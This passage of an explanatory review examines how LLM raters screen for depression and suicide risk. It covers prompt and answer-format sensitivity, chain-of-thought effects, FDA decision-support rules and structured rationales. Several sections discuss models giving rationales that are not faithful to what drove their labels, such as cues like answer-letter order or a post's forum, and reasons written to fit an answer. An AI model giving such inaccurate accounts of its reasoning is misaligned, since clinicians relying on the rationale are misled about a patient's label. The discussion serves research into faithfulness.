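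Most of the disagreement came from some raters being stricter or more lenient overall, as in the example with models A and B. Around the middle of the range, a rater that scored people one point higher on average flagged about 13 more people in 100. Typical set-ups of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80). Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had a positive questionnaire, the Qwen set-up would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral set-up would flag 80 and miss one.

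The next table shows how many decisions changed when Lin altered one choice and kept the others fixed. In the last column, every rater had to flag the same number of people, which removes differences in strictness. All figures are medians.

| Choice changed | Decisions changed at a cut-off of 10 | Decisions changed when both flag equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall total instead of eight ratings | 24% | 15% |
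| Unmentioned symptoms count as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters in reverse order | 20% | 21% |
| Whole conversation instead of the participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Psychiatrist's role instead of the questionnaire's wording | 7% | 8% |

Reversing the answer letters had the most troubling effect. In one version, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and in the other the order was reversed. The interview and the symptom questions were identical, but the share of participants flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points and by as much as 85. A model that tends to choose A regardless of its meaning would produce this effect. Unlike a change in strictness, the reversal also changed who ranked highest, so moving the cut-off would not undo it.

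Lin then applied the same procedure to 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, which were conducted by a fully automatic interviewer, and used only the participants' words. Raters with acceptable accuracy again disagreed on 40% of participants. Model choice explained 26.2% of the variance, and differences between participants explained 13.0%. Reversing the answer letters changed the share of participants flagged by 24 percentage points.

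### Checks and repairs

A clinic without questionnaire results might look for warning signs in the ratings themselves. A common check is internal consistency, or how closely a rater's eight symptom ratings rise and fall together. The typical value was very high (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum), but across raters it had practically no correlation with AUC (0.02). If a model's eight ratings all reflect one general impression, they will be consistent whether that impression is right or wrong.

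Agreement across rewordings was much more informative, correlating with AUC at 0.71 in the original interviews and 0.67 in the new ones. However, it is better for flagging problems than for finding the best set-up. The most stable set-up Lin picked for each model did no better in the new interviews than a default that used the questionnaire's own wording and digits for answers.

If a clinic has some questionnaire results, it can use them to reset the raters' cut-offs. Lin did this with 40 participants, choosing for each rater the cut-off that flagged about as many of them as the questionnaire had. On the remaining participants, disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20% and average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. The new interviews gave almost identical results.

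That is a large improvement for little effort, but flagging nobody would have been correct about 70% of the time. Typical sensitivity also fell from 83% to 56%, because most raters had been too lenient and the new cut-offs made them miss more people. A different rule, which kept at least 80% of the positive cases among the 40, held sensitivity at 78% but left disagreement at 27% and accuracy at 68%. Lin added these analyses after seeing the main results and labels them exploratory.

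Recalibration can't remove the remaining disagreement, because it changes how many people a rater flags without changing the order in which it ranks them.

### A rationale for a label that another set-up would reverse

When two raters disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must contradict the questionnaire. Lin's study tested only labels, but if every rater also had to give a rationale, then for about 40% of participants, one of two acceptably accurate raters would give a rationale for the wrong label. The clinician would normally see only one of the two rationales.

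The rationale wouldn't necessarily be unfaithful. Write $s$ for the set-up, meaning the model and all the choices around it, so that the label is

$$y = M_s(x).$$

If a clinician asks why this patient was flagged and the previous one was not, a rationale about sleep and mood can answer truthfully, because the prompt, answer format and model were the same and only what the patients said differed. What the patient said cannot explain why this set-up flagged a patient whom another would have passed, since both set-ups had the same transcript. Similarly, lenient doctors can honestly list the symptoms that led them to a diagnosis without mentioning that their colleagues require more.

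This defence doesn't work for the reversed letters, because the order of four letters has no bearing on depression, whereas a doctor's leniency is a clinical standard that someone could defend. If reversing the letters would change the label, a rationale that lists only symptoms leaves out a decisive factor. The letters are in effect a planted cue, but a model probably won't mention them because they look like part of the instructions.

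So even with a faithful rationale, a clinician can't tell how easily the label would change under another reasonable set-up. Running several set-ups shows this, and Lin recommends reporting how often they disagree. Acting only on clear majorities would leave undecided many of the people who most need a clinician's attention. After recalibration, at least 80% of the set-ups agreed on 71% of the participants, and the majority was right for 86% of these. But the undecided participants included 21 of the 45 with a positive questionnaire, compared with 22 of the 104 without one.

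### Whether asking for reasoning changes the label

Lin's models answered without reasoning. Reasoning might make their labels less dependent on such choices and more accurate, though the evidence on accuracy is mixed.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis and colleagues added "think step by step" to the prompts of five models. The correlation between the models' estimates and participants' own questionnaire totals rose by less than 0.01 for two models and fell by 0.01 to 0.03 for the other three. The only statistically clear changes in average error were a fall from 13.8 to 11.4 points for LLaMA-3.1-405B and a rise from 13.7 to 14.2 for GPT-4o-mini. The basic prompt already gave the models a procedure for finding and scoring symptoms, so the experiment compared two amounts of guidance rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

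Reasoning models did better when they reasoned for longer. Raising OpenAI's reasoning effort setting from low to high increased o3-mini's average reasoning from 453 to 2,238 tokens. Its correlation with the questionnaire rose from 0.388 to 0.422, and its average error fell from 9.6 to 8.2 points. GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.438 to 0.451 and its average error fell from 8.2 to 7.7 points, but these gains were too small to be statistically clear.

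Background information in the prompt had a larger effect on the error. When LLaMA-3.1-70B scored four groups of symptoms separately, the average error ranged from 9.6 points, with a prompt that described the typical distribution of scores, to 17.1 points, with one that combined three other kinds of information. The correlation was nearly the same for both prompts (0.41 and 0.39). As in Lin's study, the prompt mainly changed how high the scores were and affected the ranking of patients much less.

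Results in *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025) suggest that reasoning may partly make up for instructions that the prompt leaves out, which could be one reason why its effects vary. The study used 541 interviews in which trained raters had scored ten depression symptoms from 0 to 6, and compared versions of one model, Qwen 3 Next, with and without reasoning. When the prompt contained no definitions or examples, the reasoning version had a lower average error per symptom (0.97 against 1.15). With full clinical definitions and examples, the two versions had nearly the same average error (0.89 with reasoning, 0.88 without).

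The best answer format also differs between studies. Kebe and colleagues got much lower errors when a model scored each symptom separately and software added up the scores. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the error fell from 5.5 to 3.8 points on a 60-point scale. But in the PTSD study, asking LLaMA-3.1-70B directly for a total worked better than adding up its scores for groups of symptoms. This may be because Kebe and colleagues' interviewers asked about every symptom, whereas the PTSD participants answered general questions and may not have mentioned some symptoms.

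### Direct, chain-of-thought, voting and tree prompts

*Cognitive-Mental-LLM* compared four reasoning prompts on Reddit posts, all with o3-mini. One asked for a chain of thought, one took a vote over several chains, and one added worked examples. The fourth, tree of thought, had the model explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack from weak ones. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Vote | With examples | Tree |
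|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.725 | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.647 | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.692 | 0.696 |
| Suicide risk, five levels | 0.441 | 0.444 | 0.441 | 0.469 | 0.435 |
| Depression severity, four levels | 0.656 | 0.407 | 0.405 | 0.427 | 0.361 |
| Depression severity, three levels | 0.511 | 0.413 | 0.426 | 0.398 | 0.374 |

The direct answers in the first column came from the earlier *Mental-LLM* study, which used other models and, for most datasets, smaller test sets. Comparing them with the other columns therefore can't show the effect of reasoning, even though results with reasoning look better on the two yes-or-no tasks and much worse on grading depression. The other four columns are comparable with each other. Across them, voting made almost no difference, and the choice of prompt mattered most for grading depression.

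In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Chen (2026) turned off any hidden reasoning and had three models label the same posts with and without a chain of thought. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the reference labels and penalises large errors more than small ones. Each cell shows the score for the direct prompt first and for the chain of thought second.

| Model | Four levels: agreement | Severe posts missed (of 56) | Three levels: agreement | Severe posts missed (of 50) |
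|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.288 → 0.340 | 29 → 34 | 0.162 → 0.112 | 13 → 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.219 → 0.504 | 16 → 42 | 0.109 → 0.228 | 9 → 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.299 → 0.462 | 33 → 41 | 0.151 → 0.220 | 17 → 19 |

Chain of thought improved agreement with the reference labels in five of the six comparisons, including on the four-level task where *Cognitive-Mental-LLM* seemed to show a large loss. With the direct prompt, the models rated between 47% and 77% of posts as more severe than the reference label. With chain of thought, the two larger models did this much less often, which raised the overall score because most posts were not severe. In the same five comparisons, however, the models missed more of the severe posts with chain of thought, so a clinic screening for people in danger might still prefer the direct prompt.

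For DeepSeek at least, chain of thought did more than reduce overrating. When Chen used 600 labelled posts to correct the direct answers for overrating, agreement on the four-level task rose from 0.219 to 0.330, whereas chain of thought reached 0.504 without any labels.

### Why better accuracy is not evidence of faithfulness

If adding a chain of thought makes labels more accurate, writing the chain must have changed some of them, so not every label was fixed beforehand. The improvement doesn't show which parts of the chain mattered, or whether the stated reasons were among them.

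Chen's results show how the reasons a chain states can differ from the effect it has on the label. A chain might list poor sleep and hopelessness and conclude "moderate", when writing it mainly made the model less likely to choose "severe". The chain would not mention this effect. The label might be more accurate as a result, but a clinician who read the chain would attribute the improvement to the symptoms.

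Accuracy also depends on what the reference labels measure. Chen, who is not a clinician but has worked with clinicians for over five years, labelled 100 of the posts with four-level labels by clinical criteria, without seeing the reference labels. Chen's agreement with the reference labels was 0.199, while the best model condition reached 0.485 on the same posts. Chen found no depressive content in 13 of the 25 posts whose reference label was "severe". The posts come from forums on subjects such as anxiety, trauma and homelessness, and the forum alone predicted the reference labels about as well as Chen did (0.196).

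Chen allows that noisy labels or different criteria could explain the gap. But if models match these labels partly by detecting a post's subject, a chain of thought that cites symptoms of depression would be misleading about why the model chose the label, even if the label is accurate.

The gain from greater reasoning effort comes from text that the clinician can't read. OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning of o3-mini or GPT-5, so the visible rationale is a separate, much shorter text that could leave out whatever the extra 1,800 tokens contributed.

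Lower accuracy isn't evidence of unfaithfulness either. GPT-4o-mini's answers may have depended closely on its written reasoning even when "think step by step" made its PTSD scores slightly worse. Only an intervention test could show whether the reasoning was faithful in either case.

### How rationales change with the prompt

Most of these studies measured how a new prompt changed the labels, not the rationales. Yang and colleagues scored only the labels when they changed the adjective in the prompt. The PTSD study checked rationales claim by claim, but only from one model and one prompt, so it can't show whether another prompt would have produced more unsupported claims.

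In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya compared explanations from prompts with and without examples. Without examples, the explanations tended to read like checklists. With examples, they usually covered more symptoms, and most models picked up indirect signs of suicidal thoughts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted symptoms under clear headings even without examples.

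They conclude that examples greatly improve the depth and clinical validity of explanations. That may be true of the text, but a model could copy the style of the examples without changing how it reaches the label. A checklist and a paragraph can also be based on the same evidence. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some individual explanations would have differed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

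A more revealing test would start with patients whose label changes between two reasonable prompts. A researcher could ask for a rationale under each prompt, list the evidence it cites, and rerun each prompt several times to see how much the list varies when the prompt stays the same. If both rationales cite the same symptoms but weigh them differently, the clinician at least has a stable account of the patient and can do the weighing. If the evidence changes with the label, as in the invented case of the referral note, a clinician who saw only one rationale would have no sign that it left out evidence cited in the other.

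## Whether structured output makes rationales fit for clinical use

A clinician can't see what a paragraph of reasoning has left out, so some researchers replace the paragraph with something closer to a form. The model might have to score each symptom separately, quote the patient for every score, or answer a fixed series of yes-or-no questions. The case against relying on free text in a clinic runs roughly as follows:

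1. A clinician who acts on a recommendation must be able to check its basis.
2. Free text mixes what the patient said with what the model inferred, so it is hard to check.
3. Its content changes from run to run and from prompt to prompt.
4. Its fluency leads readers to trust it more than they should.
5. Clinicians therefore should not rely on free-text reasoning.

The duty to check is a professional standard, so experiments can't confirm or refute it. The next three premises are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven.

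There is good evidence that rationales mix evidence with inference. In the PTSD study, many of the wrong inferences were drawn from claims that the patient's words supported. *MiraMind* examined the same weakness by scoring the reasoning as well as the answers. An LLM judge divided each rationale into small units and labelled how each one related to the case and to the units before it. On the sample scored this way, LLaMA-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had similar accuracy (49% and 51%), but their contradiction rates were 0.5% and 4.1%. Across tasks, models read too much into weak cues and added generic clinical assumptions. Every model in that benchmark had to write its reasoning in a structured format, so structure alone doesn't prevent the problem.

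There is also good evidence that the content of rationales varies, but it counts against structured output too, because the keyword lists that changed between runs of Phi-4 and Llama came from a structured prompt.

### Physicians, lay readers and hotline counsellors

The premise about fluency has the weakest support. Afolabi and colleagues collected some relevant ratings alongside their deletion and hint experiments. They had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each answer 30 medical questions from a Reddit forum. Five physicians rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm. Ten lay participants rated how trustworthy the answers were and how easy they were to understand and act on. The raters did not know which model had written which answer.

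The physicians saw clear differences between the three models, rating ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete and the least potentially harmful. The lay participants liked all three models about equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. However, they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate.

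These results are consistent with the worry that people trust fluent text more than they should, but they don't establish it. The experiment didn't vary fluency, and the people who missed the differences weren't clinicians. None of the physicians worked in psychiatry, and they flagged an invented fact in only one of 450 ratings, so readers had few obvious errors to catch. A direct test would be to show clinicians the same wrong label with a fluent rationale, a clumsy one or none, and count how often they accepted it.

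*Dual-mode explanations for suicide risk detection in online mental health support* (Munz, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects suicide risk in chats with a Hebrew-language hotline and explains its predictions in two layers. One layer highlights the messages that contributed most to the prediction, combining four methods that each rank the messages by influence. The other uses a Llama-3.1 model to assign what the person wrote to psychological risk categories from an expert list. Hotline counsellors who tested the explanations found them more helpful and easier to understand with the categories than without them, and the categories did not add to their mental effort.

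Munz and colleagues tested the highlight layer partly for sufficiency, which is a test of faithfulness. They compared the category layer with experts' annotations, which measures how well the categories describe the person. So there is less evidence that the category layer, the one counsellors found helpful, reflects how the system reached its prediction.

### The FDA's condition for independent review

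In the United States, whether a clinician can check a recommendation also has legal consequences. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding. To qualify for the exemption, software must

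- not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
- work with medical information, such as symptoms or discharge summaries
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional
- enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for them, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these is a device, which does not ban it but brings it under the FDA's oversight.

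For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. In one of its examples, a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails this condition because the clinician doesn't get the full study reports and can't see which studies best match the patient. Another program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails partly because the clinician can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

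The word "influenced" comes close to requiring faithfulness, but the guidance describes no test of whether the variables a program lists are the ones that influenced its output. It says that some developers may need usability testing, which would show whether clinicians understand an explanation. If a program calculates risk with a published formula, the developer can identify the influential variables from the formula. An LLM can clearly list variables as key when they had little effect on its label, and the list might still do well in a usability test.

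The quality of the rationale may not affect the legal status of some mental-health systems. FDA considers that software for urgent decisions, such as an alarm for a life-threatening condition like stroke or sepsis, can't meet the review condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its output. An alert about imminent suicide risk would probably be a device for the same reason. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device.

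These rules may change. At a meeting of an FDA advisory committee in November 2025, the head of the agency's device centre said that it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental-health conditions. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating devices with generative AI. It drew hundreds of comments from patients, care providers and companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

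### What faithfulness adds to a rationale that a clinician can check

Suppose a model labels a patient "depressed" and gives as its reasons that she wakes at four every morning and can't concentrate. Her clinician can easily check the rationale because both statements are in the transcript. At the next appointment, the patient mentions that she has a newborn baby, which could also explain both symptoms. If the rationale is faithful, the label depended mainly on those symptoms, so the clinician can discount the label accordingly. Otherwise, the label may depend on something else, such as an old diagnosis in her notes, and the clinician can't tell how much to discount it.

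Faithfulness also helps a clinician avoid counting the same evidence twice, which was the danger with the unmentioned referral note.

Neither benefit matters much to a clinician who gives the label no weight. The FDA's condition describes roughly this kind of clinician, which may be why it focuses on making the basis for the label reviewable. What produced the label matters more when a clinician gives the label more weight.

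### One interview in two formats

Take an invented extract from an interview:

> I've been waking at four most mornings since Dad's operation. I still play football on Thursdays and I look forward to it. At work I read the same email three times. I'm not really eating lunch, but that's because we're short-staffed. Some days I think everyone would manage fine without me.

A free-text rationale might read:

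> The patient shows clear signs of depression, including insomnia, poor concentration, reduced appetite and feelings of worthlessness, with possible passive suicidal thoughts. Label: depressed.

The next table shows the same interview scored from 0 to 3 on each of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms. The final row is a separate safety item, because the PHQ-8 doesn't cover suicidal thoughts.

| Symptom | Patient's words | Score | Note |
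|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | "I look forward to it" | 0 | About football |
| Low mood | None | Unknown | Ask |
| Poor sleep | "waking at four most mornings" | 2 | Since father's operation |
| Tiredness | None | Unknown | Ask |
| Appetite | "not really eating lunch" | 1 | Patient blames staffing |
| Feeling bad about oneself | "everyone would manage fine without me" | 1 | "Some days" |
| Poor concentration | "I read the same email three times" | 2 | Frequency unclear |
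| Slowed or restless | None | Unknown | Ask |
| *Suicidal thoughts* | "everyone would manage fine without me" | Not in total | Ambiguous, ask today |

The recorded scores add up to 6. If the three unknown symptoms all had the maximum score, the total would be 15, so the interview doesn't show whether this patient reaches the usual cut-off of 10. The word "clear" in the free text obscures this uncertainty. The free text also describes missed lunches as "reduced appetite" and leaves out the football.

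The record makes the weak points easy to find, and a clinician could fill most of the gaps by asking four questions. But it doesn't show that a model that produced it would be more accurate or faithful, because a model could just as easily have put a 3 next to the remark about lunch.

### When the label follows from the record

If software adds up the scores and applies the cut-off, we can write the process as

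$$s_j = M(x, j), \qquad T = \sum_{j=1}^{8} s_j, \qquad y = \begin{cases}\text{depressed} & \text{if } T \geq 10\\ \text{not depressed} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_j$ is the model's score for symptom $j$ and $T$ is the total. The rule must also cover unknowns, and counting them as 0 gives "not depressed" in this case. The label depends on the recorded scores by construction, so no deletion experiment is needed to test whether they mattered. Anyone can change a score and work out the new label. If the model wrote the label itself underneath the table, the label might not depend on the scores.

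The unexplained judgement is now in the symptom scores. The model still reads the whole interview when it scores each symptom, so an irrelevant cue can affect all eight. Suppose the patient had mentioned a sister on sertraline, and this raised each score by half a point on average. The expected total would rise by 4 points, enough to take this patient from 6 to 10. Each row would look only slightly high, and the drug would not appear in any of them. This could be one reason the eight ratings in Lin's study were so consistent with each other, although real symptoms also tend to occur together.

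The studies of this approach measured accuracy. Kebe and colleagues found that scoring symptoms separately worked better, but in the PTSD study, estimating the total score directly worked better than summing the subscales. Neither result shows whether the symptom scores depended on the evidence the model would cite for them.

A stricter design would use one request to select quotations for a symptom and another, which sees only those quotations, to score it:

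$$q_j = M(x, j), \qquad s_j = M(q_j, j).$$

The sister's prescription then can't affect a score directly unless the model quotes it, but it could still affect which quotations the model selects. For example, the model might quote the missed lunches but leave out the remark about staffing. The scoring step would also lose context that a careful reader would want. But a clinician can now check the remaining judgement by comparing the quotations with the interview.

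### Evidence-Guided Diagnostic Reasoning

*Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (Yuan, Tamo and colleagues, 2025) ties each step of a diagnosis to evidence from the patient and to the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of diagnostic criteria. The prompt has the model extract symptoms from a patient-clinician conversation, match them to three candidate disorders, check the criteria for each, check for exclusions, and then give a diagnosis with reasons. The paper compares this prompt with a direct prompt and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, both of which also included the DSM-5 criteria. The table shows accuracy on a dataset of 1,339 conversations.

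| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Evidence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Claude | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gemini | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The evidence-guided prompt did best for four of the five models. But the reference labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which had applied the DSM-5 criteria to symptoms that experts had marked. A prompt that guides a model through the same criteria has an advantage in matching those labels, whether or not the model's answers would match a psychiatrist's diagnosis. The prompt also improved accuracy over a direct prompt on a second dataset with authoritative labels (from 0.57 to 0.69 for Claude), but that dataset covers conditions such as asthma and pneumonia.

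Yuan and colleagues also score the reasoning. Half of their method checks its logic against the DSM-5 rules. The other half splits the reasoning into claims and compares them with facts from the manual:

$$\text{Knowledge score} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i} a_i m_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For each claim, $a_i$ is 2 if the manual supports it, 1 if it goes beyond the manual, 0 if the manual has nothing relevant and −1 if the manual contradicts it. The number $m_i$ measures how closely the claim matches the manual's wording and concepts. Three supported claims, each with an $m_i$ of 0.8, give a score of 0.99. Adding a contradicted claim with the same $m_i$ lowers the score only to 0.98, so a serious error can have little effect on the score when the other claims are correct.

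This score compares claims with the manual, not with what the patient said. "The patient has insomnia, a symptom of major depression" could score well even if the patient sleeps well. The combined score also seems to reward the form of the reasoning. For MedLlama, it rose from 0.58 with a chain of thought to 0.77 with the evidence-guided prompt, while accuracy went from 0.69 to 0.68.

None of these measures tests faithfulness, since Yuan and colleagues report no experiment that removes the extracted evidence and checks whether the diagnosis changes. Requiring exact quotations would make the evidence easier to verify but would not show whether the diagnosis depends on it. In Afolabi and colleagues' deletion test, every reasoning step included an exact quotation, yet most deletions left the answer unchanged.

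### Expert decision rules and self-verification

Psychiatrists can also write the reasoning steps themselves. Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, describes a study in which Karthik Sarma and colleagues turned decision trees from a handbook of psychiatric diagnosis into yes-or-no questions. A GPT model answered the questions about written cases from a set of 93 teaching vignettes, and its answers determined the path to each diagnosis.

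When GPT-4o listed diagnoses without the decision trees, it found about 77% of the correct ones, but only about 40% of those it listed were correct. With the trees, it found slightly fewer of the correct diagnoses, about 71%, but about 65% of those it listed were correct. The researchers had to reword some questions because the models misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them.

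As with the sum of symptom scores, the diagnosis follows from the recorded answers by construction. A clinician who disagrees with one answer can see where the other branch leads. The tree doesn't show why the model answered "yes" to a particular question, and a wrong answer near the top can rule out the right diagnosis before the model reaches the later questions.

Sarma (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, tested a simpler rule on 106 vignettes. The model lists its diagnoses, then checks them in pairs to determine whether the patient needs both or whether one explains the other better. The table compares results before and after self-verification, with sensitivity (the share of correct diagnoses the model found) and precision averaged over vignettes.

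| Model | Sensitivity | Precision | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.63 | 133 → 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.67 | 86 → 67 |
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 108 → 72 |
| o3-pro, reasoning | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 48 → 40 |

Self-verification and the use of a reasoning model both improved precision, but neither had a statistically clear effect on sensitivity. Self-verification could not have improved sensitivity because it can only remove diagnoses. Across the four models, it removed 117 wrong diagnoses and 23 correct ones. This trade-off is good if overdiagnosis is the main danger, but less so if one of the 23 is a disorder that needs urgent treatment.

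Sarma measured only the diagnoses. The prompt told models to return a list with no other text, so there were no rationales to assess. In "self-verification", each comparison is a new request in which the two diagnoses are the only earlier output, so the model does not inspect its earlier reasoning, although the name could suggest that it does. A record of the comparisons would accurately show how the list got shorter, but not what in the vignette led the model to prefer one diagnosis to another.

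### Training a model to mark evidence or to reason in steps

Developers can also build the evidence into training. Adams, Carter and Simmons (2025), in *Evidence-Driven Marker Extraction for Social Media Suicide Risk Detection*, train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to mark phrases that signal suicide risk while it assigns a risk level. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

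$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrases}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}$$

They report an F1 of 0.76 for the phrases and an accuracy of 0.72 for the risk level, compared with 0.51 and 0.71 for a model trained only to classify risk. These numbers deserve little weight. The comparison model had no output for marking phrases, so it is unclear how it could have scored 0.51 on them. They also claim that the full model uses less than half the memory of the comparison model, although it is the same model with an extra output layer.

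Even if the numbers were sound, the design would not show whether the marked phrases explain the risk level. Both outputs come from the same internal representation of the post, but the marked phrases are not an input to the risk level. The model could mark "no reason to live" but choose "high risk" because of the time of night the poster mentions. Passing only the marked phrases to a separate classifier would make the risk level depend on them, but the classifier would ignore anything the first step missed. In one of Adams and colleagues' examples, the model marks nothing in a post whose writer describes "quietly planning my escape".

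*MiraMind* reports a related experiment on the reasoning itself, in which researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Mindora, on difficult cases with rationales rewritten as evidence, inference and judgment. They also rewarded reasoning consistent with the answer. Average performance across the benchmark rose from 0.573 for the original model to 0.693, and the average rationale shrank from 7.9 steps to 5.0. Without the rewriting, the trained model's rationales averaged 10.0 steps and contained more contradictions.

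The rewriting deliberately removed backtracking, which makes the rationales easier to read but could hide doubt. If a model would otherwise have wavered between "mild" and "severe", that hesitation might have been a useful warning. Rewarding consistency improves agreement between the rationale and the label, but a model can achieve this by writing reasons to fit its answer. The researchers say their measures do not establish that the rationales are faithful to the model's internal computation.

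### Free text as a source of questions

A clinician can still use a free-text rationale without relying on it, by treating it as a list of possibilities to look into. In the invented interview, a free-text response might raise the possibility that the early waking is due to worry about the father's operation, or that the patient has started caring for him at night. No PHQ-8 item would lead a clinician to consider either. Structured methods can also prevent a model from reaching a correct answer, as the decision trees did when they lowered GPT-4o's sensitivity.

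A rationale used like this doesn't have to be faithful. A question about night-time caring is worth asking whether or not night-time caring influenced the model's label. Variation between runs is also less of a problem, because a second run may include something that wasn't in the first.

Clinicians may not treat the text as a set of questions. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems, which can lead people to follow bad advice or overlook something the system didn't prompt them to consider. A rationale that raises three good questions could make a clinician less likely to think of a fourth. Writing down a first impression before reading the rationale should reduce this risk, but none of the studies above tested this.

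A clinic could also use both formats together, calculating any score from a structured record and showing free-text suggestions separately, worded as questions and without a label. The clinician could then trace the score to specific entries and would have some ideas about what those entries don't cover. The symptom scores would still need checking against the interview, because the fixed rule guarantees only the step from the scores to the label.
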